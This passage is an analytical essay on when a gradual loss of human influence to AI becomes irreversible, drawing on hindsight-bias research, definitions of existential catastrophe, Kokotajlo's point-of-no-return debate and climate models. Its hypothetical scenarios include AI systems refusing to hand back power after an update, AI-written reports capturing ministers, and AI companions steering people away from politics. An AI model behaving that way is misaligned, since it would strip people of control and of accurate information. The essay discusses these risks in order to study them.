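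Only 2.1% of the students who were given an ending in the first experiment said that it had been certain, so the experiments don't show that hindsight makes everything seem inevitable. The groups were also small, mostly about twenty people, and the results haven't always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear effect. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The large replication is a good reason to believe in the bias, but the exact effect sizes from 1975 deserve little weight.

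### When did peace become certain?

Students who have never heard of the Gurkas may be easy to sway. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied professional observers of world politics, who had well-developed views about the events they were asked to consider. One event was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba before reaching a peaceful settlement.

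The experts answered two questions about the crisis. In one, they started from the end, when a peaceful outcome was certain, and worked backwards to 16 October, estimating how likely a peaceful outcome had been on each day. These estimates form an inevitability curve, which reaches 100% at the end. In the other, they estimated how likely any more violent ending had been on each day. These estimates form an impossibility curve, which falls to zero.

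The two questions are equivalent. The crisis was going to end either peacefully or more violently, so on any given day the probabilities of the two endings must add up to 100%. If a peaceful ending was 80% likely, a more violent one was 20% likely.

When the experts judged the violent endings as a single group, the totals only slightly exceeded 100%. Tetlock and Lebow then had experts "unpack" these endings into more specific ones, based on distinctions such as whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or whether anyone used nuclear weapons. When they added up the probabilities of the specific endings, the violent alternatives looked much more likely, and the totals rose well above 100%.

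The date at which peace became inevitable therefore depends partly on how we ask the question. Suppose we call peace inevitable once the chance of anything worse drops below 5%. An expert who considers "war" in general might choose a date several days earlier than the same expert would after considering a naval clash, an air strike and a nuclear exchange separately, even though the events of 1962 are the same in both cases.

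Thinking harder did not necessarily make the experts' unpacked answers more accurate, since probabilities that add up to more than 100% can't all be right, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put more effort into imagining alternatives risk giving too much probability to too many of them. They also found that experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more prone to the opposite fault, rejecting the suggestion that history had nearly gone another way. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both questions and adjusting the answers until they are consistent.

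The same problem would probably affect judgements about AI. Someone who asks when the loss of human influence became inevitable will tend to think of its causes, such as competition between firms, while someone who asks when recovery became impossible has to consider ways it could still have happened, such as a general strike, a treaty, help from abroad, or an accident that destroys half the data centres. If AI resembles the missile crisis in this respect, people who consider these possibilities one at a time will place the point of no return later. They could be correcting an oversight or giving too much weight to unlikely rescues.

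### A narrator who knows the ending

Readers of a story told from the future are much like Fischhoff's students who were given an ending. When the experts at the end of Christiano's 2021 story look back and say that no sudden event could have been avoided, the earlier chapters seem to lead to that conclusion. False endings had the same effect as true ones in Fischhoff's experiment, so an invented ending can make a plot look more convincing without adding evidence for it. The effect may be weaker for fiction, because the students thought their ending was real and readers of a scenario know that it isn't.

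Historians run a similar risk. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman writes that knowing how things turned out makes historical explanation possible but also tempts historians to treat the outcome as predetermined. He calls this bad history, because events rarely look predetermined to the people living through them. Historians at least have to deal with documents that may contradict their account, while a scenario writer chooses the ending and writes all the documents.

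When a narrator says that by some year everything was out of human hands, the certainty comes from the author. A character living in that year could have correctly believed the same thing, but it would have been a forecast. Other people would have told the character, with equal certainty, that things were fine or that the last chance had gone ten years earlier.

Readers can check how much of the narrator's certainty the plot supports. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking, at any stage of a historical argument, whether a reader could predict what happened next. A strong argument should make this possible. To apply the same test to a scenario, one could cut Christiano's story at the line where everything is out of human hands, remove the earlier hints about the ending, and ask readers how likely people are to regain control within twenty years. If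 they said 30%, most of the narrator's certainty would have come from the removed text. The answer would show whether the story had given its readers a reason to believe the loss was permanent, though not what would happen in reality.

### Late knowledge can still be knowledge

These arguments are about what people can know at the time, and judgements made afterwards can still be true. The Thirty Years' War, for example, did begin in 1618. *Danto's Dialectic* reads Danto as a defender of historical knowledge who wanted to show that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to it are what make it possible. On this reading, the historian's later position is an advantage, because only someone who comes later can know how long the war lasted.

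A turning point may be real even if people recognise it only later. A pathologist may discover in June that a patient's cancer had already spread in March, when every scan looked clean. A better scan in March might have found the spread.

In the invented country, too, an official in year 6 could have compared the training time with the teachers' retirement dates and named the deadline before it passed. Pilots routinely make a similar calculation before take-off, when they work out how far they can fly and still have enough fuel to return.

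But in year 6 the official could at best have estimated the chance that an engineer would invent a faster course in year 10. Closer inspection helps when the deadline depends on something that already exists, such as a training time, and much less when it depends on what people have yet to invent or decide. Real societies will have deadlines of both kinds. Writers also dispute whether a point of no return is a fact about the world at all.

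Judgements made in hindsight can also turn out to be wrong, which is a reason to take them seriously as claims. Gill and colleagues describe a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped being an issue in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. British and American archives later showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

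Gill and colleagues want historians to write down what they expect closed archives to contain, and how confident they are, before the archives open. A historian could do this for a small loss of control that has already happened, such as when a ministry can no longer run its computer systems without a contractor. They would first use public records to estimate when the ministry could last have taken the work back. The internal files, once released, might show whether it still had the staff to do so then.

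## What makes a loss of influence irreversible

When the grid order fails in year 15, the invented country can't recover by itself, but it could if a neighbour sent engineers. Whether its loss is irreversible therefore depends on the meaning of the word. Writers on gradual failure use "irreversible" and "permanent" for several different situations, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

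### Four grades of irreversibility

In the strictest sense, a loss of influence is irreversible if it is physically impossible to undo, as it would be if everyone were dead. The invented country's loss is less severe, because its people can undo it, but only with outside help.

Sometimes people could regain their influence, but no one will accept the hardship required. Suppose the country could retrain officials from old manuals, but only by switching off the automated offices for ten years and living with power cuts and half-empty shops. Parliament could choose this but always declines. In other cases the hardship would be acceptable, but recovery is very unlikely. For example, it might depend on a dozen governments happening to shut down their data centres in the same week.

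A loss can move from one grade to another. If the neighbours automate their own offices and lose their engineers too, the country's position gets worse even though nothing inside it has changed. A faster way to train officials may make recovery cheap enough for parliament to accept.

### What "effectively irreversible" has to mean

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" in their abstract and "global and permanent" in their summary, and in their conclusion they warn that people might end up in a position where recovery is impossible. These claims differ in strength. Kulveit and colleagues also call the loss an existential catastrophe, which means it has to last for most of humanity's future.

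In these stories, a loss of influence is irreversible if people are very unlikely ever to regain it, by any route. Recovery doesn't have to be physically impossible. In the milder outcome, people are alive, have money and still vote, and no law of nature stops them from governing again. One reason to think recovery unlikely is a lack of outside help. Other countries could help a single country recover, but if the loss is global, no unaffected country is left to ask. Another reason is that recovery would require great sacrifices, though this is too weak by itself, since people who refuse to make them today may agree after a disaster.

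Saying that people will never regain their influence is a strong claim, because even a small yearly chance of recovery becomes a large one over centuries. If the chance is 1% every year, people have a 63% chance of recovering within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. For the total chance to stay below 1% over ten thousand years, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about one in a million.

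The total chance of recovery would also stay low if the yearly chance shrank quickly. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would be only about 2%. A gradual-failure story therefore needs a reason why the yearly chance would be almost zero from the start or fall quickly, not just a reason why recovery would be very hard in a typical year. Kulveit and colleagues' main reason is that institutions would no longer need people. This would apply every year, but it would have to be strong enough to make the yearly chance that low.

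### Permanence in the definition of existential catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys how philosophers have defined the term. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He omits the word "permanent", but Greaves notes that he makes clear elsewhere that he means permanent destruction.

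In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that to lose our potential is to get "locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form that has little or no value. If people lost influence but stayed comfortable, their world would have to belong to the third group to count as a loss of potential, and it isn't obvious that it does, because comfortable lives have some value. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell, people would lose an enormous amount of potential because they could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose. Someone who thinks those ends would have been unremarkable can accept Kulveit and colleagues' account of what happens and still deny that it is an existential catastrophe.

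"Potential" could mean several things. Greaves first considers defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, hardly anything destroys our potential, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, she points out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. She also describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humans die out. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, yet the takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe.

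She therefore prefers to measure the loss by expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by how probable they are. Simplified, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future, E(extinction) is its value if humanity died out painlessly at once, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

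On this approach, irreversibility is a matter of degree, because the expected loss depends on how likely the dictatorship is to be overthrown. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future before the dictatorship was worth 100, a lasting dictatorship is worth 5, and overthrowing it would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has lowered the expected value by 94 points, which makes it a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. With a 30% chance of overthrow, the expected value is 33.5, so the loss is 66.5 points and the takeover is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

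The inequality doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could equal that of extinction. She considers the case unrealistic and adds "permanent" to her preferred definition to exclude it. She says one could also add "irreversible", but each extra condition makes a definition less simple and less widely applicable.

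A loss can also be judged irreversible either by what actually happens or by the odds of recovery at the time. If only what actually happens counts, nobody living under the dictatorship can be sure that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, since the dictatorship may yet fall. Greaves prefers to go by the evidence, which lets people call the takeover an existential catastrophe immediately. On that definition, though, people might still recover from an existential catastrophe.

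Her approach also separates a catastrophe from its discovery. In another of her examples, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictator's inner circle knows, and everyone else goes on organising a resistance. Finding out would be terrible news for the resistance, but Greaves doesn't want to count it as a second catastrophe, so she asks what an event would cause instead of what it would be evidence for. The vote in year 15 was a discovery of this kind.

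### Whether a catastrophe needs a moment

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe sets no limit on how long the destruction of our potential may take. Kasirzadeh reads him as holding that such a catastrophe is by nature the decisive moment of human history, which would exclude a gradual loss if a "moment" had to be as short as a day or a week. But Ord uses the word loosely elsewhere. At the start of *The Precipice*, the "crucial moment in the history of our species" is the whole era in which people have been able to destroy themselves. That passage describes our own time rather than defining catastrophe, but a moment that long could easily contain a fifty-year loss of influence.

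One of the definitions Greaves considers handles gradual losses well. It counts a period as a catastrophe if the expected value of the future falls by a large fraction between its start and its end. The expected value is based on objective chances, meaning how likely outcomes really are given the state of the world, regardless of what anyone knows. Suppose the whole world follows the invented country's path and loses 6 of its original 100 points every year for fifteen years. With the threshold α at 50%, none of the first nine years is a catastrophe by itself, but together they are, because they remove 54 points.

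Greaves mentions the industrial revolution as a possible "existential eucatastrophe", a term she borrows from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The industrial revolution took decades, so if it can count as one event, a slow loss of influence can too.

The same definition can date the catastrophe surprisingly early when prospects fall unevenly. In the original story, most of the drop came in year 6, with the vote against the reserve of officials. If the same thing had happened everywhere, so that no neighbour could help, the catastrophe would have occurred that year, even though parliament's orders still worked.

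### Little influence and no realistic way back

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They keep these conditions separate by using one quantity, from 0 to 1, for how much influence people have now and another for the probability that a given hazardous process will not end in permanent loss. They don't present the influence scale as a calibrated measure.

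Very low influence is often temporary. Norwegians had little say over their state during the German occupation of 1940 to 1945, but they regained their influence when it ended. An observer in 1942 could have measured their influence perfectly and still not known whether the loss would last.

Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that low odds of recovery prove a loss is permanent. They make the same point about collapsed civilisations, some of which might take centuries to rebuild and still be recoverable. A failure to recover by a certain date doesn't show that recovery will never come. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain out of reach.

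This is stricter than Greaves's approach. In her example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, Sienicki and Sienicki would report a high risk of permanent disempowerment, whereas Greaves would say an existential catastrophe had already happened. A forecasting question about "permanent disempowerment by 2050" could therefore resolve differently depending on which definition its author had in mind.

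The difficulty is the word "realistic". If a 1% chance of overthrow is too small to be a realistic means of recovery, then low odds are enough to make the loss irreversible after all. Greaves raises this problem about "live" possibilities, which people sometimes contrast with merely theoretical ones, and argues that the difference must be one of probability. Anyone who applies the two-part test needs a rule for when a means of recovery is too improbable to count.

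### When recovery costs too much

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, to draw attention to dramatic, short-lived problems. Governments then spend their money and experts on emergencies and neglect prevention. In this account, institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and cut it. Human judgement gets worse as they use it less, which leads them to delegate more to AI.

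Sahoo's "reversibility threshold" is the point after which normal institutional processes can no longer reverse the decline. An institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but a rational one won't spend the money, because it also has crises to fund and AI systems do the work better. The threshold depends on how fast AI progresses and how deeply institutions delegate to it.

A simple model accompanies the argument. If C is the institutions' capacity to challenge and change AI recommendations, then

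C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

where D is the share of decisions they delegate and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if it doesn't. With full delegation and no practice, institutions lose 17% of their capacity a year and more than half of it in four years. Sahoo reports that they cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years, and that standard safeguards such as formal channels for challenging decisions delay this without preventing it. The delayed date is 25 to 35 years in the main text and 25 years, give or take four, in a chart.

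These figures are poor evidence of when a loss becomes irreversible. In the equation as written, capacity can never rise, even if a government spends its entire budget on training. The equation also doesn't determine where the threshold lies, and Sahoo treats its location in real systems as an open research question. The case for irreversibility therefore rests on the economic argument.

That argument fits gradual-failure stories well, because it explains how people could fail to recover without anyone stopping them. But it combines two situations. In the first, people could afford to rebuild but prefer to spend the money on something else. In the second, rebuilding would cost more than everything they still control. Sahoo mostly describes the first but also writes that recovery becomes infeasible "even if political will exists", which is true only of the second. The difference matters in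 practice because one frightening week could persuade parliament to pay for the reserve of officials if it costs 2% of the budget, but once it costs more than the whole budget, parliament can no longer pay for it even if it wants to.

### Four hard cases

A comfortable population might never ask for power back from the AI systems that run everything, even though the systems would return it if asked. By the two-part test, these people are not permanently disempowered, since asking is a realistic means of recovery. Human influence is an ability, and they have it even if they never use it. Greaves's approach can lead to the opposite conclusion because expected value depends on what people will probably do. If they will almost certainly never ask, and the future is far poorer as a result, they have lost as much as if the systems had refused. Greaves considers measuring potential by what humanity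 would achieve if it acted as well as possible, an option Ord also discusses, but rejects it because in many of the worst scenarios nobody expects people to act that way.

It seems better to say that these people have kept their influence and wasted it, because the remedy is to persuade them rather than fight anyone. But this holds only while they are still able to want to ask. Chin and colleagues include the inability to change one's goals among the ways of losing control, so a population whose AI companions steer every conversation away from politics might already have lost control. The systems must also still comply when asked. If an update in year 40 makes them refuse, people lose their influence that day, and nobody finds out because nobody asks. People could guard against this by taking back some small power every few years to check that they still can.

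Suppose people lose their influence and regain it after ten thousand years. The loss was reversible, and if humanity lasts a million years, the interruption takes up 1% of its history. Judged by the value actually lost, it was hardly an existential catastrophe, though it may have been one given the odds at the time. Greaves suggests describing an unlikely escape of this kind as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with the word "permanent" in her preferred definition, unless permanence also depends on what the evidence suggested at the time. The choice of label would make no practical difference to the four hundred or so generations who lived without influence, so a claim about irreversibility is much more useful if it states a period, such as a lifetime or a thousand years.

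In the third case, one country keeps control of its affairs while all the others lose theirs. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to a group and a level. Here, the country's citizens control their schools and power stations but perhaps not the climate or the oceans, and humanity as a whole no longer controls most of what it once did. Whether the loss is permanent depends largely on this country, because it could supply the outside help that the others need. However, it may be unwilling to help, or too weak. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. A country with 1% of the world's output might be able to preserve the knowledge of how to govern without being able to restore it anywhere else.

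In the last case, people no longer want influence. According to the entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether none, some, or most or all of the people in them want them. On his account, a society can be locked into a terrible future that nearly everyone in it wants. That is a strong claim about other people's lives, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that deciding which forms of influence matter involves value judgements.

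When people stop wanting influence, it matters how that happened and whether they could regain it if they changed their minds. Adults who discuss the question freely and then hand their government to machines have made a choice, perhaps a bad one. If the machines spent thirty years persuading them, it is much less clear that the choice was theirs. In either case, their grandchildren may disagree with the decision. If the grandchildren can reverse it, the society has only delegated its power. Otherwise, it has lost its influence for good, even if the first generation consented.

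## The point of no return depends on who could act and how

The invented country's neighbours could still rescue it after its own parliament had lost control. Any date after which recovery is impossible therefore applies to a particular group, and the date may be later for another group.

### The date Kokotajlo wanted people to forecast

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), Kokotajlo argued that people should plan around the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He wrote it because people who expected powerful AI soon kept telling him in conversations about careers that a long degree was a poor investment, since AI might take over before they could use it. The loss of that ability to reduce risk could come years before an AI holds political power, and years before milestones that forecasters often use, such as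 the world economy doubling in four years.

In one of his three examples, somebody has built a superhuman AI agent but not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AI may need years to conquer the world, but the people who see the danger can no longer prevent this.

Another is a short story of gradual failure. Weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than the methods for making them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. The risk reducers wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

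In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Powerful factions with more money and data use it until politics becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo says that, alternatively, the community trying to reduce AI risk may have fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth.

That last possibility shows how much the date depends on the group. A community can pass its own point of no return by quarrelling, even if no AI system changes, and a rival group with the same aims might be unaffected. In the example of the unreleased agent, too, the developers could still prevent the disaster if they all held back, but nobody else has time left to persuade them.

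Kokotajlo ends the post by cautioning that influence might not disappear in one day, and that a gradual loss over several years might already have begun. He asks readers to keep these possibilities in mind, but for gradual-failure stories they are the central case. In a later edit, he also separated points of no return that AI causes from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Both kinds matter to someone choosing a degree, since a war could also end their chance to be useful.

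### A falling ball

A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong agreed that people have to prevent an outcome before it happens, but disliked the wording of Kokotajlo's post, which seemed to treat the point of no return as a feature of the world. In the commenter's view, it is a feature of somebody's plan and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

The critic's example was a 1 kg ball in free fall. When does it become impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until we know what we can stop it with. Suppose we have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) is too great. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so if it starts from rest, its momentum after t seconds is 1 × 9.8 × t. A net that can hold a momentum of p therefore has a deadline of

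t = p / 9.8

A net that holds 19.6 kg m/s gives a deadline of 2 seconds, and a net that holds 29.4 kg m/s gives 3 seconds. (The comment states the net's limit in units of force, but the formula needs momentum.)

If the ball falls from 78.4 metres, it lands after 4 seconds, so a net that holds 39.2 kg m/s can catch it at any time before then. If the weakest net takes half a second to put up, we have to decide to use it within 1.5 seconds, even though it could hold the ball until 2 seconds. The invented country had a similar gap between the last useful vote, in year 6, and the retirement of the last teacher at the end of year 12.

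The critic pointed out that it would be odd to use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline already depends on the net. A government could make this mistake with AI. Suppose its advisers put the point of no return at 2035, assuming that it can regulate companies but can't seize data centres. The government can't tell from that date alone whether the power to seize data centres would be worth having. It also needs an estimate of the date that assumes it has this power.

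But a date can depend on the intervention and still be objective. Once we have chosen the weaker net, the 2-second deadline is a physical fact, and anyone who thinks it is 5 seconds is wrong.

Kokotajlo agreed with the point about interventions but said he had not made the mistake himself. In his post, he had used "we" to mean a group, or even a single person, whose present influence could shrink drastically. Another reader also thought the objection was already answered by the opening sentence, which is about an ability that people lose.

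### Losses that began long ago

The critic raised another objection, which is harder to answer. Real influence is so complicated that there is probably no usefully identifiable point of no return, and if there were one, that would be surprising and need explaining. Someone who is pessimistic about AI and expects it soon should think that most of the chance has already gone, a little at a time. Some of it went when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The date of the point of no return depends on further assumptions, unlike the date of a takeover, which would be a physical event with a definite time.

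Kokotajlo did not accept that most of the loss had already happened. He had meant to measure the loss from the influence people have now, though he admitted that the post had not made this clear. By that measure, the point of no return comes when people lose most of the little influence they have left, even if they had far more five years ago.

The reply does exclude the Greeks. But a "now" without a date is an awkward baseline, since it moves forward with whoever is asking.

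Another commenter defended the date as a simplified model, using the example of the film *Armageddon*. The asteroid has to be blown up early enough to miss the Earth, so a planner who knows only the date of impact will make useless plans. The critic did not really dispute this, but thought an author who uses a simplified model should say so. Kokotajlo offered to add that to the post if it went further in the forum's yearly review. By then their views were fairly close, and they differed mainly in emphasis. The critic saw a continuous loss of influence that any single date could only roughly approximate, while Kokotajlo had put the date in the title and the continuous loss in a closing remark.

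The approximation may be good enough for planning a degree. It is less useful when people disagree about whether the date has passed, because they may have different groups, interventions or levels of influence in mind, and a date alone doesn't specify any of these.

### Recoverability

One way to avoid this is to start with the continuous quantity and derive the date from it. The recoverability of human influence, for an actor A at time t, is

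R(t) = the maximum, over all actions a open to A at time t, of P(influence is at level h or higher at time t + T, if A does a)

To find R(t), we list everything the actor could do at time t, estimate how likely each action is to restore influence to level h within a period T, and take the highest probability. If people still have their influence, "restore" means keeping it until the end of the period. The point of no return is the time after which R(t) stays below a chosen cut-off.

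For the invented country's parliament, h means that its orders decide who gets the electricity, and T is ten years. In year 6 parliament can still train the reserve of officials, so R is high, perhaps 0.9. In year 7 R is close to zero, because no remedy available to parliament would still be in place in year 17. Any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.85 gives the same date for the point of no return. For a neighbour with spare engineers, R might still be high in year 15.

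The word "stays" is needed because recoverability can rise again. Parliament's recoverability, for example, would have risen if in year 10 an engineer had found a quicker training course.

The phrase "open to A" needs a more careful definition. The commenter who defended the simplified model also noted that, on an extreme reading of what people could do, there is almost never a point of no return. No law of physics ever prevents somebody from sitting down at a computer and typing in the source code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is.

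A locked safe with a six-digit code raises the same problem. One of the million codes will open it, so if we take the maximum over codes, a thief's chance on the first attempt is 100%. But a thief who doesn't know the code has a one-in-a-million chance. For recoverability to be a useful concept, the actions must be plans that the actor could work out from what it knows or could find out in time. Training a reserve of officials was such a plan, because parliament debated it, but typing out a safe superintelligence is not.

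### Six invented years

The invented country has an unusually sharp deadline. Suppose instead that AI spreads through the whole world economy and the actor is a coalition of large governments able to act as one. Its recoverability over six successive years is 0.80, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03, and stays low afterwards. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them.

The coalition passes the point of no return in year three if the cut-off is 0.5, and in year five if it is 0.1. Two historians who agreed on every fact about these years could therefore differ by two years about when it became too late if they used different cut-offs.

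The largest drop in percentage points, 25, comes between years one and two, when the coalition crosses neither cut-off and ends with a still better than even chance. A government that watched only for the point of no return would let the year with that drop pass. As a proportion of the remaining chance, the largest drop is the last one, from 0.08 to 0.03, which removes more than 60%, compared with about 31% for the first.

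If people measure loss from the present, the point of no return is always ahead of them, however much they have already lost. With the same numbers, suppose they place it where recoverability falls below half its present value. In year one the cut-off is 0.40, which puts the date in year three. If they ask again in year three, they start from 0.35, so the cut-off is 0.175 and the date moves to year five. By year five they start from 0.08, and the date moves to year six. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the baseline, for instance at the influence people had on 1 January 2027.

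Now consider a weaker actor, a single government whose only useful move is to persuade the coalition to act. Its recoverability is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the coalition's recoverability. If its chance of persuading the others also falls over time, the figures might look like this:

| Year | Coalition's recoverability | Chance of persuading the coalition | Single government's recoverability |
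|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Under 0.01 |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the single government passes its point of no return in year three, two years before the coalition. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is already below the cut-off in year one. Saying that it has passed a point of no return would then be misleading, because it may never have been above the cut-off.

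Kokotajlo's risk reducers resemble the single government, since in all of his examples they need companies or states to act for them. Their point of no return should therefore come before that of the companies and states, so a researcher who says it's too late and a minister who says the government could still stop the catastrophe may both be right.

Humanity as a whole is at the other end of the scale. If everyone alive agreed to shut down the data centres, they could probably do so until very late, perhaps until machines controlled enough of the world's weapons to prevent it. People who say "we can always turn it off" often seem to have this actor in mind. But nobody can choose universal agreement as an action. Millions of separate actors would have to bring it about, each with a much lower recoverability.

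### Actors who could act but won't

The essay *AI timelines and points of no return*, discussed on LessWrong in 2025, describes a "soft" point of no return, when AI systems are so powerful that people could in theory still turn them off but there isn't enough geopolitical will left to do it. According to the essay, this point is quite likely to come before the "hard" one and is roughly as difficult to recover from.

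One reader objected that it is strange to speak of a point of no return, because political will is absent now but might appear later and might then disappear again. The author answered that the soft point is reached only when will can't come back, because everything is so captive that there is "not really any independent will to govern left".

A lack of will lowers an actor's recoverability (R) only when it is someone else's. R measures the best action open to an actor, whether or not the actor will take it. A cabinet that could switch off the data centres tomorrow but doesn't intend to still has a high R. Campaigners trying to persuade that cabinet may have a very low R, because its reluctance limits what they can achieve. If the cabinet's willingness changes with every election, the campaigners' R will rise and fall with it, and most of the drops won't count as the point of no return under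 the "stays below" condition.

Capture, unlike reluctance, also lowers the cabinet's own recoverability. If ministers learn about the world only from reports that AI systems write, and those reports never give them a reason to act, they could hardly arrive at a plan to switch off the data centres on their own. A captured cabinet and a reluctant one look much the same from outside, because neither does anything.

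The author also thinks we have already passed some smaller points of no return. A single member of the G20, a group of large economies, could once conceivably have decided on its own to prioritise banning the development of superintelligence. The objecting reader thought this was still conceivable and listed ways it might happen. China's leader might order a secret study, then demand international negotiations and threaten war. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that opposed it, or army officers might seize power with "stop AI" in their programme. The reader admitted that none of these scenarios was pleasant or sure to work.

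The scenarios show that the probability is above zero, which the author could concede while keeping most of the argument. "Conceivable" covers everything from a 1% chance to a 90% chance. If the author puts a lone country's recoverability at 0.02 and the reader puts it at 0.2, a list of scenarios won't resolve their disagreement.

Another reader of *AI timelines and points of no return* proposed a later point, when the people in charge have lost either the ability to discover that an AI system is misaligned or the power to respond. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, this reader places that point at the authorities' decision to clear the suspect system. If researchers had never caught the system, the point would have come earlier, with decisions such as spending too little computing power on alignment checks. This view treats knowledge as part of the ability to act. A committee may have the legal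 power and the technical means to shut a system down, but it won't find the right plan if it has no evidence that the system is dangerous.

### A calculated point of no return

To support his argument, Kokotajlo quotes Ord, who cites climate change as a case where effects lag so far behind causes that people could pass the point of no return long before the harm arrives. Researchers have worked out dates for that point.

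Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, asked how late the world could start cutting carbon dioxide emissions and still keep warming below a given limit in 2100. They built a small model that calculates carbon dioxide in the air from emissions, and temperature from carbon dioxide. They fitted it to the results of a large international set of climate models and added random variation to match the spread among them. For a given policy, they ran the model many times with each starting year, moving the start later until the share of runs that ended below the limit fell below a chosen probability. That starting year was the policy's point of no return.

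The policies differ in speed. Under moderate mitigation, the share of renewable energy rises by 2 percentage points a year. Under fast mitigation it rises by 5, and under extreme mitigation emissions stop overnight. For a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the latest starting dates are:

| Policy | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
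| Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

These dates are based on what was known in 2018 and assume that emissions would grow by 1% a year until the policy began. They are useful here because they show that, for the same atmosphere, the point of no return could be 2022 or 2056, depending on how fast people can act and how much risk they accept.

As with the falling ball, the point of no return depends on the means available, which here are policies. Aengenheyster and colleagues contrast their dates with a quantity that doesn't depend on the speed of the policy, the total amount of carbon that people can still emit. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, it was 424 billion tonnes from 2015 onwards. In their model, a world that does nothing uses this up around 2050, so even a world that could stop all emissions in a day has to do so by about then. A world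 that cuts emissions more slowly has to start earlier because it keeps emitting during the transition.

In the definition's terms, the actor is the whole world acting together, h is the temperature limit, and the cut-off is the chosen probability. The end date is fixed at 2100 instead of a set number of years after the start. The extreme policy corresponds to the maximum over all physically possible actions, and as with humanity as a whole, it is doubtful that anyone could choose it. Even the "moderate" policy was ambitious, given that renewables' share of the world's energy rose only from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015.

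Defining the policy differently changes the date again. Aengenheyster and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis by Thomas Stocker in which emissions fall by 5% a year once action begins, and the 2°C limit becomes unachievable after 2017. Stocker's calculation also leaves out uncertainty about the climate, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable. A newspaper reader would still have seen both described as the moment it becomes too late.

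A new technology can also move the date later. If people could remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, the date for moderate mitigation with a 67% chance would move from 2035 to 2042. For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, it would move from 2018, the year of publication, to 2026. A country that planned around the later date but never got the technology would find out too late that the earlier date had applied.

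Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as robust to within a few years, which is slightly generous. Their model scales up the warming effect of carbon dioxide to allow for other gases, and changing that scaling factor by 10% moves the 2°C date under extreme mitigation by six to eight years. Switching from moderate to extreme mitigation moves the date by sixteen years, so in this model the date depends more on what people are able and willing to do than on that uncertainty about the physics.

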